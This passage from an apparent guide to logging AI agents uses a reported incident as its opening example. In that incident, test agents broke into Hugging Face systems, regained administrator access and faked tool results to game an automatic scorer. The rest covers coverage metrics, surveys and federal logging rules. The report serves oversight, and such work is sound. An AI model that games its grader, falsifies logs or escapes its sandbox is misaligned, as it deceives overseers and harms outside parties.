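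The agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical account, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on a sandbox the agent had used. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible and wanted a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed that motive.

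The records had gaps that a good minimum log would have avoided. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators had to estimate those times and check their method against 20 exact ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To find out how much was missing, the investigators looked for the action that had sent each of 100 random messages, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other organisations can run the same check by looking for the log entries behind a sample of known effects, such as payments.

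Agents also falsified some of the records, faking tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The fakes that the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the transcripts, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. The investigators also could not rule out changes to the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server. This is strong evidence for sending log entries promptly to a store that agents cannot reach.

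Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, which an organisation could afford for a serious incident but not for routine review.

The analysis was still not fully reliable. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents, which overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of them summarised an agent's deceptive code change without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Having an unrelated model read the transcripts would reduce this worry, but people should still check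 the most important findings against the original records.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates and could redact non-public information, and its own response was out of scope. The METR findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did on those dates, but they are not an independent check on OpenAI's account of how it handled the alerts.

### How far this applies to ordinary firms

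Most firms will never run tests like these. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards and gave them hacking tasks, many of which were impossible. In its preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with the instructions and harness that customers get. OpenAI has an interest in this result and measured it after the incident, but the direction is believable, since a refund agent with two narrow tools is much less likely than the test agents to break into another company's systems.

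The known incidents are also a poor sample. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests because OpenAI's incident had happened in one, so finding problems there is unsurprising. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports a further case from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an Anthropic agent was behind fake identities. The institute also tests models, so this case too comes from a place where people were looking for problems. These incidents therefore show that a test can do serious harm when its isolation fails, but not that tests are riskier than everyday use.

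This selection effect also makes it hard to measure how much records help. A firm with no logs may never learn that its agent did something wrong, so its incidents are missing from the comparison. The cases that became public probably make agent records look more complete than they usually are.

Most failures are likely to be less dramatic. When Google DeepMind reviewed a million coding-agent tasks, it found that most of the flagged events were due to misreadings or overeagerness. Most firms should also expect something closer to Meta's internal data exposure in March than to an attack by hundreds of agents. Wrong payments and leaked files may well account for more of these firms' expected losses than sandbox escapes, and their rankings should reflect that.

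But ordinary firms do wrongly assume, as Anthropic and its partner did, that a test has no connection to the outside world. The online shop might test a new version of its refund agent on made-up orders while the test copy is still connected to the real payment service. If the log records which payment service received each request, a program can raise an alert the first time the test copy contacts the real one.

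## How to measure and report logging coverage

Before July, OpenAI's programs for reading models' reasoning mostly watched its coding agents, and then research agents broke into Hugging Face. An organisation can only notice a gap like that if it compares the agents it logs with all the agents it runs. Coverage expresses this comparison as a fraction:

coverage = (total for the deployments logged to a stated depth) ÷ (total for all deployments)

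Logging coverage can be measured as a share of deployments, sessions or expected loss. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure should also give the logging depth, the denominator and the date, because changing any of them can change it substantially.

### The same six agents, counted three ways

Suppose that on 30 September 2026 the company with six agents has full logs for its refund, coding and test agents. It keeps the minimum log for the meeting summariser and the support agent. For the CV screener, it has only a record of its own calls, which does not meet the minimum because the vendor does not disclose the version. The figures are invented, and the losses are the yearly estimates from the ranking.

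| Deployment | Depth of log | Sessions in September | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Full | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Coding agent | Full | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| Sandboxed test agent | Full | 4,000 | $60,000 |
| Meeting summariser | Minimum | 60,000 | $3,000 |
| Read-only support agent | Minimum | 20,000 | $10,000 |
| Vendor-hosted CV screener | Company's own calls only | 1,000 | $100,000 |
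| Total | | 100,000 | $473,000 |

The company could truthfully report any of these six percentages:

| Denominator | Full logging | Minimum log or better |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 3 of 6, or 50% | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Sessions | 19,000 of 100,000, or 19% | 99,000 of 100,000, or 99% |
| Expected loss | $360,000 of $473,000, or 76% | $373,000 of $473,000, or 79% |

Most of the gap between 19% and 76% comes from the meeting summariser, which runs 60% of the sessions but accounts for less than 1% of the expected loss. The share of sessions is the probability that an investigator would have a full record of a randomly chosen session, while the share of expected loss shows whether the logging budget went to the agents that could do the most damage.

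The share of expected loss is the easiest measure to inflate because it depends on estimates. If the company counted only its own losses from the CV screener, not those of rejected applicants, the screener's expected loss would fall to $5,000 and coverage would rise to 95%. Uncertainty about the test agent's chance of escaping matters much less, since coverage would still be 73% with the lowest estimate.

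The company estimates that full logs and review for these three agents would prevent $160,000 of losses a year, or 34% of total losses. A board might also misread 76% coverage as meaning that logging prevents 76% of the losses.

Even the number of deployments depends on how the company counts. If the refund agent ran under separate permissions in five countries, it would count as five deployments, and full logging would cover 7 of 10. The company should therefore report all three shares and use the same counting rules in every report.

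### Agents missing from the denominator

Suppose a search of gateway traffic finds six agents, two of which are missing from the inventory. The company now knows of eight deployments, so full logging covers 3 of 8, or 37.5%, even though no logging has been turned off. If those two agents ran 3,000 sessions in September, the share of sessions that are fully logged falls to 18%.

The share of expected loss becomes unknown, because nobody has assessed what the two agents can do. It would fall below half if their combined expected losses exceeded $247,000 a year. The company may be able to rule that out by checking their permissions.

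The overlap between the inventory and the search gives a hint of how many agents are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The inventory lists six agents, the search found six, and four are in both, so the estimate is 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9 agents. The two lists together contain eight, which would leave one more to find. The estimate is very rough with numbers this small, and it assumes that the two lists miss agents independently. An assistant on an employee's personal account would probably be missing from both, so nine is more likely to be too low than too high.

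Since the break-in, OpenAI has changed the denominator it uses for monitoring coverage. Its stated goal for monitoring models' reasoning is "covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools". If OpenAI had monitored 95% of its internal coding agents before July, a report of 95% coverage would have been accurate for those agents but would have left out the workloads where the attack began.

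The goal is stricter than a logging target because a program has to examine each workload's available reasoning and actions, but OpenAI's report gives no deadline and no figure for current monitoring coverage. Other organisations should also be careful about copying the denominator, because a CV screener that only produces a score may have no tools and would then be left out of the count, even though it can lead to someone being denied a job.

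Coverage can also fall because a company adds agents. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, estimated from a December 2025 survey that large US and UK firms had 3 million agents. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the estimate had reached about 7.2 million by June. Both totals are rough, but if the company's six agents grew to 14 at about the same rate and it still fully logged only three, its coverage of deployments would drop from 50% to 21%.

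### Checking that the logs are complete

A company may count a deployment as fully logged because logging is switched on, even though the log misses some of what the agent does. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how complete a log is. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions, such as tool calls and approvals, that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that an investigator can recover for each recorded action. A log that lists every database query without its arguments or results would score 100% for action coverage but poorly for fidelity.

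A log can have a high average coverage score and still omit a field that a rule depends on. If the refund agent's log answers six of the seven questions about every refund, its average coverage is 86%. But if the unanswered question is always whether anyone approved the refund, nobody can use the log to check a rule that requires approval. Nian and colleagues prove that when the record omits a field that a rule depends on, the result is "undecidable", however many events the log contains. They therefore also measure the share of an organisation's rules that can be decided from its records.

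Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can mean different things. One harness might write "success" when the payment service confirms a refund, while another writes it as soon as the tool returns without an error. Before combining figures from the two harnesses, the company has to check what each entry means.

Comparing the refund agent's log with the payment service's records gives the best estimate of action coverage and can also reveal unexplained refunds. If the service made 1,240 refunds in September and 1,237 have a matching tool call in the log, action coverage for refunds is 99.8%. The company can compare the coding agent's log with the code repository's list of changes, and the test agent's log with the firewall's list of outside connections. If the CV screener's vendor sends an invoice with the number of screenings, the company can compare that with the number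 of calls it logged.

Matching works only if the other system keeps its own record and can distinguish the agent's actions from those of an employee whose login the agent uses.

A company can also carry out known test actions and count how many appear in the log. Suppose a tester runs 60 actions across the three fully logged agents, and 57 appear. The overall rate is 95%, but all three missing entries are among the 12 actions that the tester forced to time out. The log lost a quarter of the time-outs and none of the other actions, which points to a fault in how the harness handles time-outs.

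The test actions need to include errors, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, because Nian and colleagues report that records often omit these or represent them poorly. The team that maintains the harness should not know the test schedule, and the accounts team needs a way to remove test refunds from its totals. Even if the log captures all 60 of 60 test actions, it could still be losing up to 5% of such actions. OpenAI says it is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its monitoring and other controls work.

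Sequence numbers reveal entries that disappear after the harness writes them. The harness numbers its entries consecutively, so if the store has entries 4,306 and 4,311 but none in between, four entries are missing. If the harness crashes and the last few entries never arrive, there is no later number to reveal the gap. The harness can regularly send its latest number so that the store can detect when it is missing recent entries. An action that the harness never tried to log gets no number, so this check cannot replace matching or test actions.

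When an approval is missing from the log, none of this shows whether nobody approved the action or the entry was lost. Nian and colleagues suggest that the system could mark the start and end of each phase of a run, but they regard the problem as open. The minimum log's "not required" entry resolves only the simplest cases.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* advises that security teams need complete, searchable logs to investigate incidents. If an employee cannot retrieve the record of a randomly chosen refund, the company should count that record as missing.

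### What "no incidents found" means

A month without reported incidents is reassuring only if the company would probably have discovered one. Let f be the chance that a serious failure happened during the month, and d the chance that the company would have discovered it. If nobody reports a failure, the chance that one happened anyway is f(1 − d) ÷ (1 − fd).

Suppose f is 20% for two agents. The first has full logs and regular review, so d is 80%. The second has sparse records that nobody reads, so the company would hear about a failure only through a complaint, and d is 5%. After a month without reports, the chance of an undiscovered failure is about 5% for the first agent and 19% for the second, barely below the original 20%.

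When a company starts logging an agent properly, the number of recorded incidents will often rise even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A manager who compared incident counts could conclude that the logged agents were getting worse and the unlogged ones were safe. Public incident lists have the same problem. A participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues complained that the incidents people monitor depend heavily on news coverage.

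The company also cannot apply the failure rate of its high-risk agents to the rest. It chose those agents because they have powerful tools and difficult tasks, which may make them fail more often, but they may also fail less often because more people have looked for and fixed their faults. Most of the summariser's possible mistakes, such as attributing a remark to the wrong person, have no equivalent in refunds.

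### A small random sample from every tier

The company can avoid this guesswork by reviewing a few randomly chosen sessions from every tier. For agents with only the minimum log, the harness should keep the full content of the chosen sessions, since a reviewer may need the original text to recognise a mistake. The harness should choose the sessions before they start, so that their outcomes cannot affect the choice.

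Suppose reviewers read 200 random sessions from the three fully logged agents and find 10 failures, a rate of 5%. They also read 200 from the summariser and the support agent and find 2, a rate of 1%.

| Group | Sessions in September | Failures in 200 reviewed | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, coding and test agents | 19,000 | 10 | 950 |
| Summariser and support agent | 80,000 | 2 | 800 |
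| Total | 99,000 | | 1,750 |

If the company had applied the 5% rate to all 99,000 sessions, it would have estimated 4,950 failures, nearly three times as many. Combining the samples would also overstate the failure rate, giving 3% (12 failures in 400 sessions) instead of the estimated overall rate of 1.8%.

Reviewing the 400 sessions would take about 13 hours at two minutes each. The estimate for the summariser and the support agent is rough, since 2 failures in 200 sessions are consistent with anywhere from about 100 to 2,900 failures in 80,000. But it would show that the low-risk agents may produce nearly half of all failures, even if most of those failures are minor.

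The CV screener needs its own sample. If the company had drawn 200 sessions from the screener, the summariser and the support agent together, it would have expected only two or three screenings. Very small samples can also be falsely reassuring, because the summariser's failure rate could still be as high as 45% after a month in which all five reviewed summaries were correct.

### What surveys show about actual coverage

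Most of the published figures come from surveys sponsored by companies that sell agent management or security products. These include Gravitee's survey, Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, a survey for Saviynt that Dataconomy describes, and one that Microsoft commissioned. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, ran a survey paid for by Token Security and another for Zenity, which appears in its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Token Security and Zenity both helped write the questionnaires.

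| Survey | Respondents | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee (vendor) | 750 technology leaders in the US and UK, December 2025 | 47% of agents "not actively monitored and not secured" |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security (vendor) | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 68% highly confident that they can see their agents; 82% found unknown agents in the past year |
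| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity (vendor) | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | 15% said that 76–100% of their agents have a defined owner |
| Akto (vendor) | More than 100 security leaders, 2025 | 21% have a complete, up-to-date inventory of agents and their connections |
| Saviynt (vendor), in Dataconomy | 235 senior security leaders at large enterprises | 92% lack full visibility of AI identities |
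| Microsoft (vendor) | More than 1,700 data security professionals, 2025 | 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents |

Gravitee's figure comes closest to a coverage rate, but published accounts of it disagree. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) puts the average at 53%, while the other figure is 47%. Because the two add up to 100%, someone may have swapped the shares of monitored and unmonitored agents.

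CSO Online also reports that Gravitee multiplied an average of 36.9 agents per business by an estimated 85,250 businesses with at least 250 employees to get a total of 3.15 million agents. Of these, 47% is 1.48 million and 53% is 1.67 million, so Gravitee's headline figure of 1.5 million is probably based on 47%. This does not show which percentage is correct.

The accounts also differ in wording. CSO Online describes agents that are "not actively monitored and secured", which could include an agent with monitoring but poor security. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that 47% of agents were running without oversight. None of these phrases refers to logs, and an agent could have a complete log that nobody actively monitors.

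The evidence that companies do not know how many agents they have is somewhat better, because several surveys with different sponsors support it. In the Token Security survey, 41% of respondents had found unknown agents more than once. The press release's headline, that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, is an overstatement, because respondents said they had discovered such agents during the past year and so knew about them when they answered. The sponsors also sell tools for finding or controlling agents, so they benefit from alarming results.

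Wang and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which only 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. This figure is also self-reported, and a company could have mature governance on paper without complete logs. None of these surveys measured the share of agents or sessions with records good enough to reconstruct what happened, so a company cannot use them to judge whether 19% or 76% coverage is typical.

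### A coverage statement for a board or auditor

Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", a short report on how well someone could audit an agent system. A board also needs totals for the whole organisation and a list of what the organisation cannot see. A participant in Rao and colleagues' study said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, so the coverage statement should give ranges where possible.

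The company with six listed agents and two newly found ones might write the following, using the invented figures above.

> **AI agent logging: position on 30 September 2026**
>
> The company knows of eight AI agents: six listed in its inventory and two found in September by searching gateway traffic. The refund, coding and test agents have full logs. They make up 37.5% of known agents and ran 18% of known sessions in September, but the company estimates that they account for 76% of the expected loss from the six agents it has assessed. It has not yet assessed the two new agents, so the share of total expected loss is unknown. The meeting summariser and the support agent keep a minimum log of their actions, the authority for them, their sources and their effects. The payment service recorded 1,240 refunds by the refund agent in September. The log contains 1,237 of them, and the company has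 not yet explained the other three. Of 60 test actions on the fully logged agents, 57 appeared in the log, and the missing three were all calls that timed out. Reviewers found 10 failures in 200 random sessions from the fully logged agents, and 2 in 200 from the summariser and the support agent. The second result suggests about 800 failures in the month, with a plausible range of 100 to 2,900. The company does not observe how the vendor's CV screener reaches its scores, when the vendor changes the model, or what the two new agents have done beyond the model calls that passed through the gateway. It also does not see the full prompts for nearly all of the 80,000 summariser and support sessions, agents that employees use through personal accounts, or agents on suppliers' servers that are missing from the inventory. It has found no incidents involving the CV screener or the two new agents, but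 its records would not have revealed most kinds of failure in them.

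## How to move from partial to full logging

The company that knows of eight agents has full logs for three of them, and its coverage statement lists several things the company cannot see. It needs to close those gaps in stages, each with a test that shows when that stage is done.

### What "full" means as an end point

Full logs for every agent would be the wrong goal. In the invented example given earlier, a full log of the meeting summariser costs $10,000 a year and prevents $600 of losses. It might also break EU data-protection law, which limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A company would struggle to show that it needs a transcript of every staff meeting to check a tool that writes summaries.

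A better end point is for every known agent to have the log its tier requires. Top-tier agents have full logs, as far as the law and the vendors allow. The others have at least the minimum log, plus any detail their owners have a specific reason to keep. An agent that falls short has a written exemption with an expiry date. A company could get there with full logs for only half of its agents, and could stop meeting the requirement the next day if someone gave an agent a new tool.

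### Six stages and their exit tests

| Stage | Work | Exit test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the inventory | List every deployment with its owner, tools, permissions and data access | Two searches a month apart, using different sources, find no unlisted agent |
| Require the minimum log of new deployments | Make the log a condition of access to live systems | A colleague tries to launch an agent without a log and fails |
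| Bring existing top-tier agents to full logging | Instrument them in order of losses avoided per dollar | All test actions appear in the log, including errors and time-outs, and the log matches the records of the systems the agent changes |
| Bring the rest to the minimum | Use shared capture points where possible, then work agent by agent | An outsider can reconstruct three random runs of each agent |
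| Deepen by rank | Add detail or review where it would prevent the most loss | Reviewers recognise most of the errors that a tester has planted |
| Re-check | Repeat the tests every quarter and after major changes | None, because this work continues for as long as the agents run |

The stages can overlap. The rule for new deployments should start at once, because it doesn't depend on the inventory and every week without it adds to the backlog. If the company with 200 uninstrumented agents launched ten more each month without logs, it would have 320 to instrument after a year. At five days each, the extra 120 would take 600 days of work.

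Nobody can prove that an inventory of agents is complete, so the completeness test only shows when further searching is no longer worthwhile. Engineers should still start instrumenting the top-tier agents they already know about, even if searches keep finding more.

The percentage of agents logged is useful for tracking progress, but it is a poor test of whether logging of the top tier is complete. A company that logged 95% of 200 agents would leave out ten. A team with a deadline would probably leave out the ten that were hardest to instrument, and these could include the company's most dangerous agents.

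### The US government's attempt

The closest large precedent is a US programme to improve the security logs of federal agencies. It followed an attack on SolarWinds, whose network-management software many agencies used. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) responded with *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), a memorandum known as M-21-31. It defined four levels of event logging and gave agencies two years to reach the highest.

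The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later checked 23 civilian agencies. The table combines Young's levels and deadlines with the August 2023 count from GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023).

| Level | Logs the agency keeps | Deadline | Agencies at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
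| EL0, not effective | Some of the most critical logs are missing | None | 17 |
| EL1, basic | The most critical | 27 August 2022 | 3 |
| EL2, intermediate | The most critical and those of intermediate criticality | 27 February 2023 | 0 |
| EL3, advanced | All required logs | 27 August 2023 | 3 |

The count makes some agencies look further behind than they were. An agency stayed at EL0 if any of its components failed to keep a required log, and one official told GAO that his agency had met 98% of the EL1 requirements but was still at EL0. The scoring also did not reward agencies for following Young's advice to start with high-impact systems and high-value assets, because an agency that had done so would have scored the same as one that had barely begun.

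Officials from 17 agencies cited funding or resource constraints. The agencies had two years to pay for staff, licences and tools. One agency estimated that the work would take over nine years without more money for contractors. Seventeen agencies needed more storage, 12 had gaps in technology or complications such as old systems, and 8 were short of staff. One agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and expected to need 70.

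In December 2022, more than three months after the EL1 deadline, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released guidance to help agencies decide what to deploy, collect and store first.

### What replaced M-21-31

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded M-21-31 in May 2026. Vought, the director of OMB, credits M-21-31 with improving agencies' basic capabilities but says that some of its requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility", were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the logs had become expensive to maintain and that agencies needed new tools to make sense of them.

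The new memorandum, M-26-14, sets minimum logging for every system and adds more according to risk. Agencies must keep their logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. They report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that is 98% finished can now show it. Each system is still rated at the level of its weakest element, so good coverage cannot make up for short retention.

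Two of those elements are the share of a system's hardware and software listed in a central inventory, and the share of listed items with usable logs. If both refer to the same inventory, multiplying them gives the minimum share of all items that have usable logs.

| Level | Items in the inventory | Inventoried items with logs | All items with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
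| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

A system at Level 1 could therefore lack logs for nearly two-thirds of its equipment. At the top level, the requirement is about 90%, not the 95% a quick reading suggests. An organisation that copies these thresholds for its agents should report the multiplied figure.

In August 2026, CISA published the Logging Reference Architecture, its advice on how to meet the memorandum (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*). Agencies must submit a plan within 90 days of publication and reach Level 3 within 320 days, by mid-2027. No deadline had arrived by early October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the new approach works better. The schedule is ambitious, since 20 of the 23 agencies missed a two-year deadline under the old rules, but Level 3 requires less than EL3 did.

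### What carries over to agents

The lesson about money applies most directly. Setting a deadline doesn't provide the engineers to meet it, so a company should reserve the engineering days for each stage before it announces a date. It should also report progress for each agent, so that a team can see the benefit of finishing the logging for the most dangerous one.

CISA's new advice also applies to agents. It bases each decision about what to log on a question that someone would need to answer during an incident. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* explains that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless because its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. CISA provides one checklist for designing a logging system and another for testing whether it works in practice, which is also the purpose of the exit tests above.

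The storage problem that federal agencies faced mostly does not carry over to agent logs, so their spending on storage is a poor reason for a company to postpone logging its agents. At the AWS price of $0.50 per GB, receiving 70 terabytes a day would cost $35,000 a day, or nearly $13 million a year. The bank with 100,000 agent sessions a month would produce at most 1 terabyte in that month.

The required fields don't carry over to AI agents either. Vought's minimum would identify the account that issued the kettle refund and the order record that changed, but it doesn't require a record of the help page the agent had read. His instructions to CISA about AI cover using it to monitor logs, not logging what AI agents do.

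A company can also usually reduce the risk before the logging is ready, by taking a tool away from an agent or having employees do the agent's work for a few weeks. Federal agencies often lack this option, because they can hardly turn off an old benefits system over poor logs.

### When a shared capture point should come first

Following the risk ranking strictly can waste effort when one piece of work would serve many agents, because it means completing the logging for every high-risk agent before starting on the rest.

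Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers could spend 40 days instrumenting one high-risk agent that runs on an old harness, which would prevent $20,000 of losses a year. They could instead spend 30 days setting up a gateway that gives 80 low-risk agents the minimum log. With a little review, the log would prevent $300 of losses a year per agent, or $24,000 in total. The gateway should come first because it would prevent $800 of yearly losses per day of work, compared with $500 for instrumenting the high-risk agent.

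Which job should come first depends on how many agents the gateway brings up to the minimum log. The two jobs are equally worthwhile at 50 agents, and below that the high-risk agent should come first. Since a gateway misses some of what agents do, an engineer should first trace one run from each of, say, ten of the 80 agents and count how many would pass the reconstruction test. If only five would, the estimate for all 80 drops to 40, and the high-risk agent should come first.

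A gateway for tool calls may be more useful than one for model calls alone. IMDA suggests using the Model Context Protocol layer, which sits between agents and a company's systems, to log every interaction between them. The same layer can filter out sensitive data and limit agents to approved servers, so setting it up would give the company some restrictions as well as logs.

Federal experience supports sharing logging services. Two of the three agencies that reached EL3 on time, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, told GAO that earlier work to consolidate or streamline their security services had helped. Three agencies are too few to prove this, and the explanations are the officials' own, but other examples also support sharing. Agencies that use Cloud.gov, a shared government hosting platform, inherit EL1 compliance without extra set-up, according to the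 platform's own guide, *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*. CISA also announced that Microsoft would automatically switch on expanded logs for agencies that used its audit service and double the default retention to 180 days, which meant that no agency had to build that logging itself.

Sharing also means that one failure can affect many agents' logs. Help Net Security reports that CISA warns central storage can become a "fragile chokepoint". CISA prefers to collect data in whatever way suits each source and share the processing afterwards. If the gateway in the example stopped recording, the company would lose logging for 80 agents at once. M-21-31 required an alert in near real time whenever logging stopped unexpectedly, and a company should apply the same rule to its gateway. Top-tier agents should also have a second record in the harness or the system they change.

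Even when the gateway comes first, the company should not let the high-risk agent run unchanged for another 30 days. It can limit what the agent does in the meantime.

### Measures for agents that are still waiting

Narrowing an agent's permissions is usually the easiest interim measure. GovTech, for example, gave its coding agents narrow permissions while it began to set up central logging, and widened their abilities only in the second phase. This order gives teams a reason to finish the logging, because they have to produce the records before they can have a more powerful agent. Once they have that agent, they gain little from the records.

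If an agent needs a dangerous permission to be useful, a person can approve each use. Tencent's coding agent, which IMDA describes, can read files without approval but has to ask before editing them, and permission to edit lasts only for that session. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Expiring permission is better for an agent that isn't logged yet, because there are no records to show that permanent permission is safe.

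If an employee must approve each of the 400 emails an agent drafts in a month, and each takes two minutes to check, the approvals take about 13 hours. The employee may also stop checking carefully. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. If someone approved all 400 emails in a few seconds each, the approvals would offer little protection. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when nobody is available to approve it, since otherwise actions would go ahead unchecked whenever the approver was away.

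Suspension is a last resort for agents that could do serious, irreversible harm and whose work people can take over. One example is an old agent that deletes customer accounts through a harness no one on staff understands. Suspending only its ability to delete might be enough.

An agent that keeps running below its required standard needs an exemption. The CV screener's might read as follows, with invented details:

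The vendor-hosted CV screener is exempt from full logging until 30 June 2027. Its logs lack the screener's version and the profile it extracts from each CV, because the present contract does not oblige the vendor to supply them. In the meantime, a recruiter reads a candidate's CV before rejecting them, and the recruitment system records when the recruiter opened it. The head of recruitment owns the exemption, and the chief risk officer approved it. If the records are still missing when the exemption expires, recruiters stop receiving the screener's scores.

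The owner benefits from keeping the agent running, so someone else should be the approver. The last line matters most because it specifies what happens if everyone is busy on 30 June.

### Four quarters for the company's agents

The company starts on 1 October 2026 from the position in its coverage statement. It has already instrumented its refund, coding and test agents, but still has to deal with the screener, the two newly found agents and some repairs. Suppose the owners of the new agents say that one writes and sends sales emails and the other translates product manuals. The email agent belongs in the top tier because nobody can take back a sent email, and the translation agent belongs in the bottom tier.

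| Quarter | Work | Exit test | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | Rank the two new agents; block launches without a minimum log; repair the logging of time-outs; open talks with the screener's vendor | Two searches find no more unlisted agents; a trial launch without a log fails; all 60 test actions appear | The sales agent drafts emails and an employee sends them; recruiters read every CV before a rejection |
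| January–March 2027 | Full logging for the sales agent; minimum log for the translation agent through the gateway | An outsider reconstructs three random runs of each | Same measure for the screener; the sales agent may send emails once it passes |
| April–June 2027 | Sign a contract that supplies the screener's version, a run identifier and the extracted profile | An outsider can tell which version scored a made-up applicant and what profile it used | The exemption ends on 30 June |
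| July–September 2027 | Keep full prompts for a random 10% of support conversations; rank all eight agents again | Reviewers recognise most planted errors; no exemption is past its date | None |

The screener's expected loss is as large as the refund agent's, but the company leaves it until the third quarter. Logging it depends on talks with the vendor's lawyers, which the company's engineers can't speed up. The talks start in the first quarter, and the recruiters' reading protects applicants in the meantime. The schedule also leaves five months before the AI Act's logging duties begin on 2 December 2027, in case the vendor needs longer and the company has to replace it.

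The company should add the support agent's extra detail last because that agent's expected loss is small and it already has the minimum log. If the company lost an engineer in the spring, it should postpone this work. It should keep the launch rule whatever happens, since dropping the rule would create a new backlog.

At the end of the year, four of the eight agents would have full logs and the other four would have at least the minimum. Full logging would cover 50% of known deployments, up from 37.5%. That rise understates the improvement, because in October 2026 the company could not have said what three of its agents had done.

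### Do temporary tiers become permanent?

Organisations may never finish the later stages, because once the most dangerous agents have good logs, the pressure to continue falls and engineers move to other projects. Interim measures can also become permanent. IMDA describes how the software company Stability Solutions has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects this control to become unnecessary as the agent improves, but without a test or a date for removing it, such a control can stay in place indefinitely.

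The federal record supports the objection. GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the event-logging requirements. According to GAO, all 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026, nearly three years after the final deadline. An open recommendation means the agency had not supplied enough evidence to close it, so some agencies may have nearly met the requirements. But OMB replaced the requirements before any agency had closed its recommendation, and GAO will now check the agencies' progress against the new requirements.

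The agencies could miss their deadlines and carry on as before. An exemption for an agent should instead be set up so that the agent loses a permission unless someone acts. IMDA describes a similar arrangement for the payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that lists the records the agent may read and the most it may transfer. A company could similarly let the sales agent send emails for one quarter at a time, renewing the permission only if the agent's log passes the test.

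Managers will override an exemption's automatic expiry if the consequence is too painful. A head of sales whose agent brings in orders will press hard for an extension, and will probably get one if the alternative is shutting the agent down. If the agent instead goes back to writing drafts that an employee sends, the loss is smaller and the company is more likely to enforce the expiry. The company can also require booked engineering days before it grants an exemption, and tell its board how many exemptions are open and how old the oldest is.

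Some agents should keep thinner logs permanently. The company has decided, for example, that the meeting summariser shouldn't have a full log. Recording this as a decision rather than an exemption, along with the changes that would reopen it, keeps the list of exemptions short enough for someone to read. If an exemption comes up for a second renewal, the company should either pay for the logging or retire the agent.
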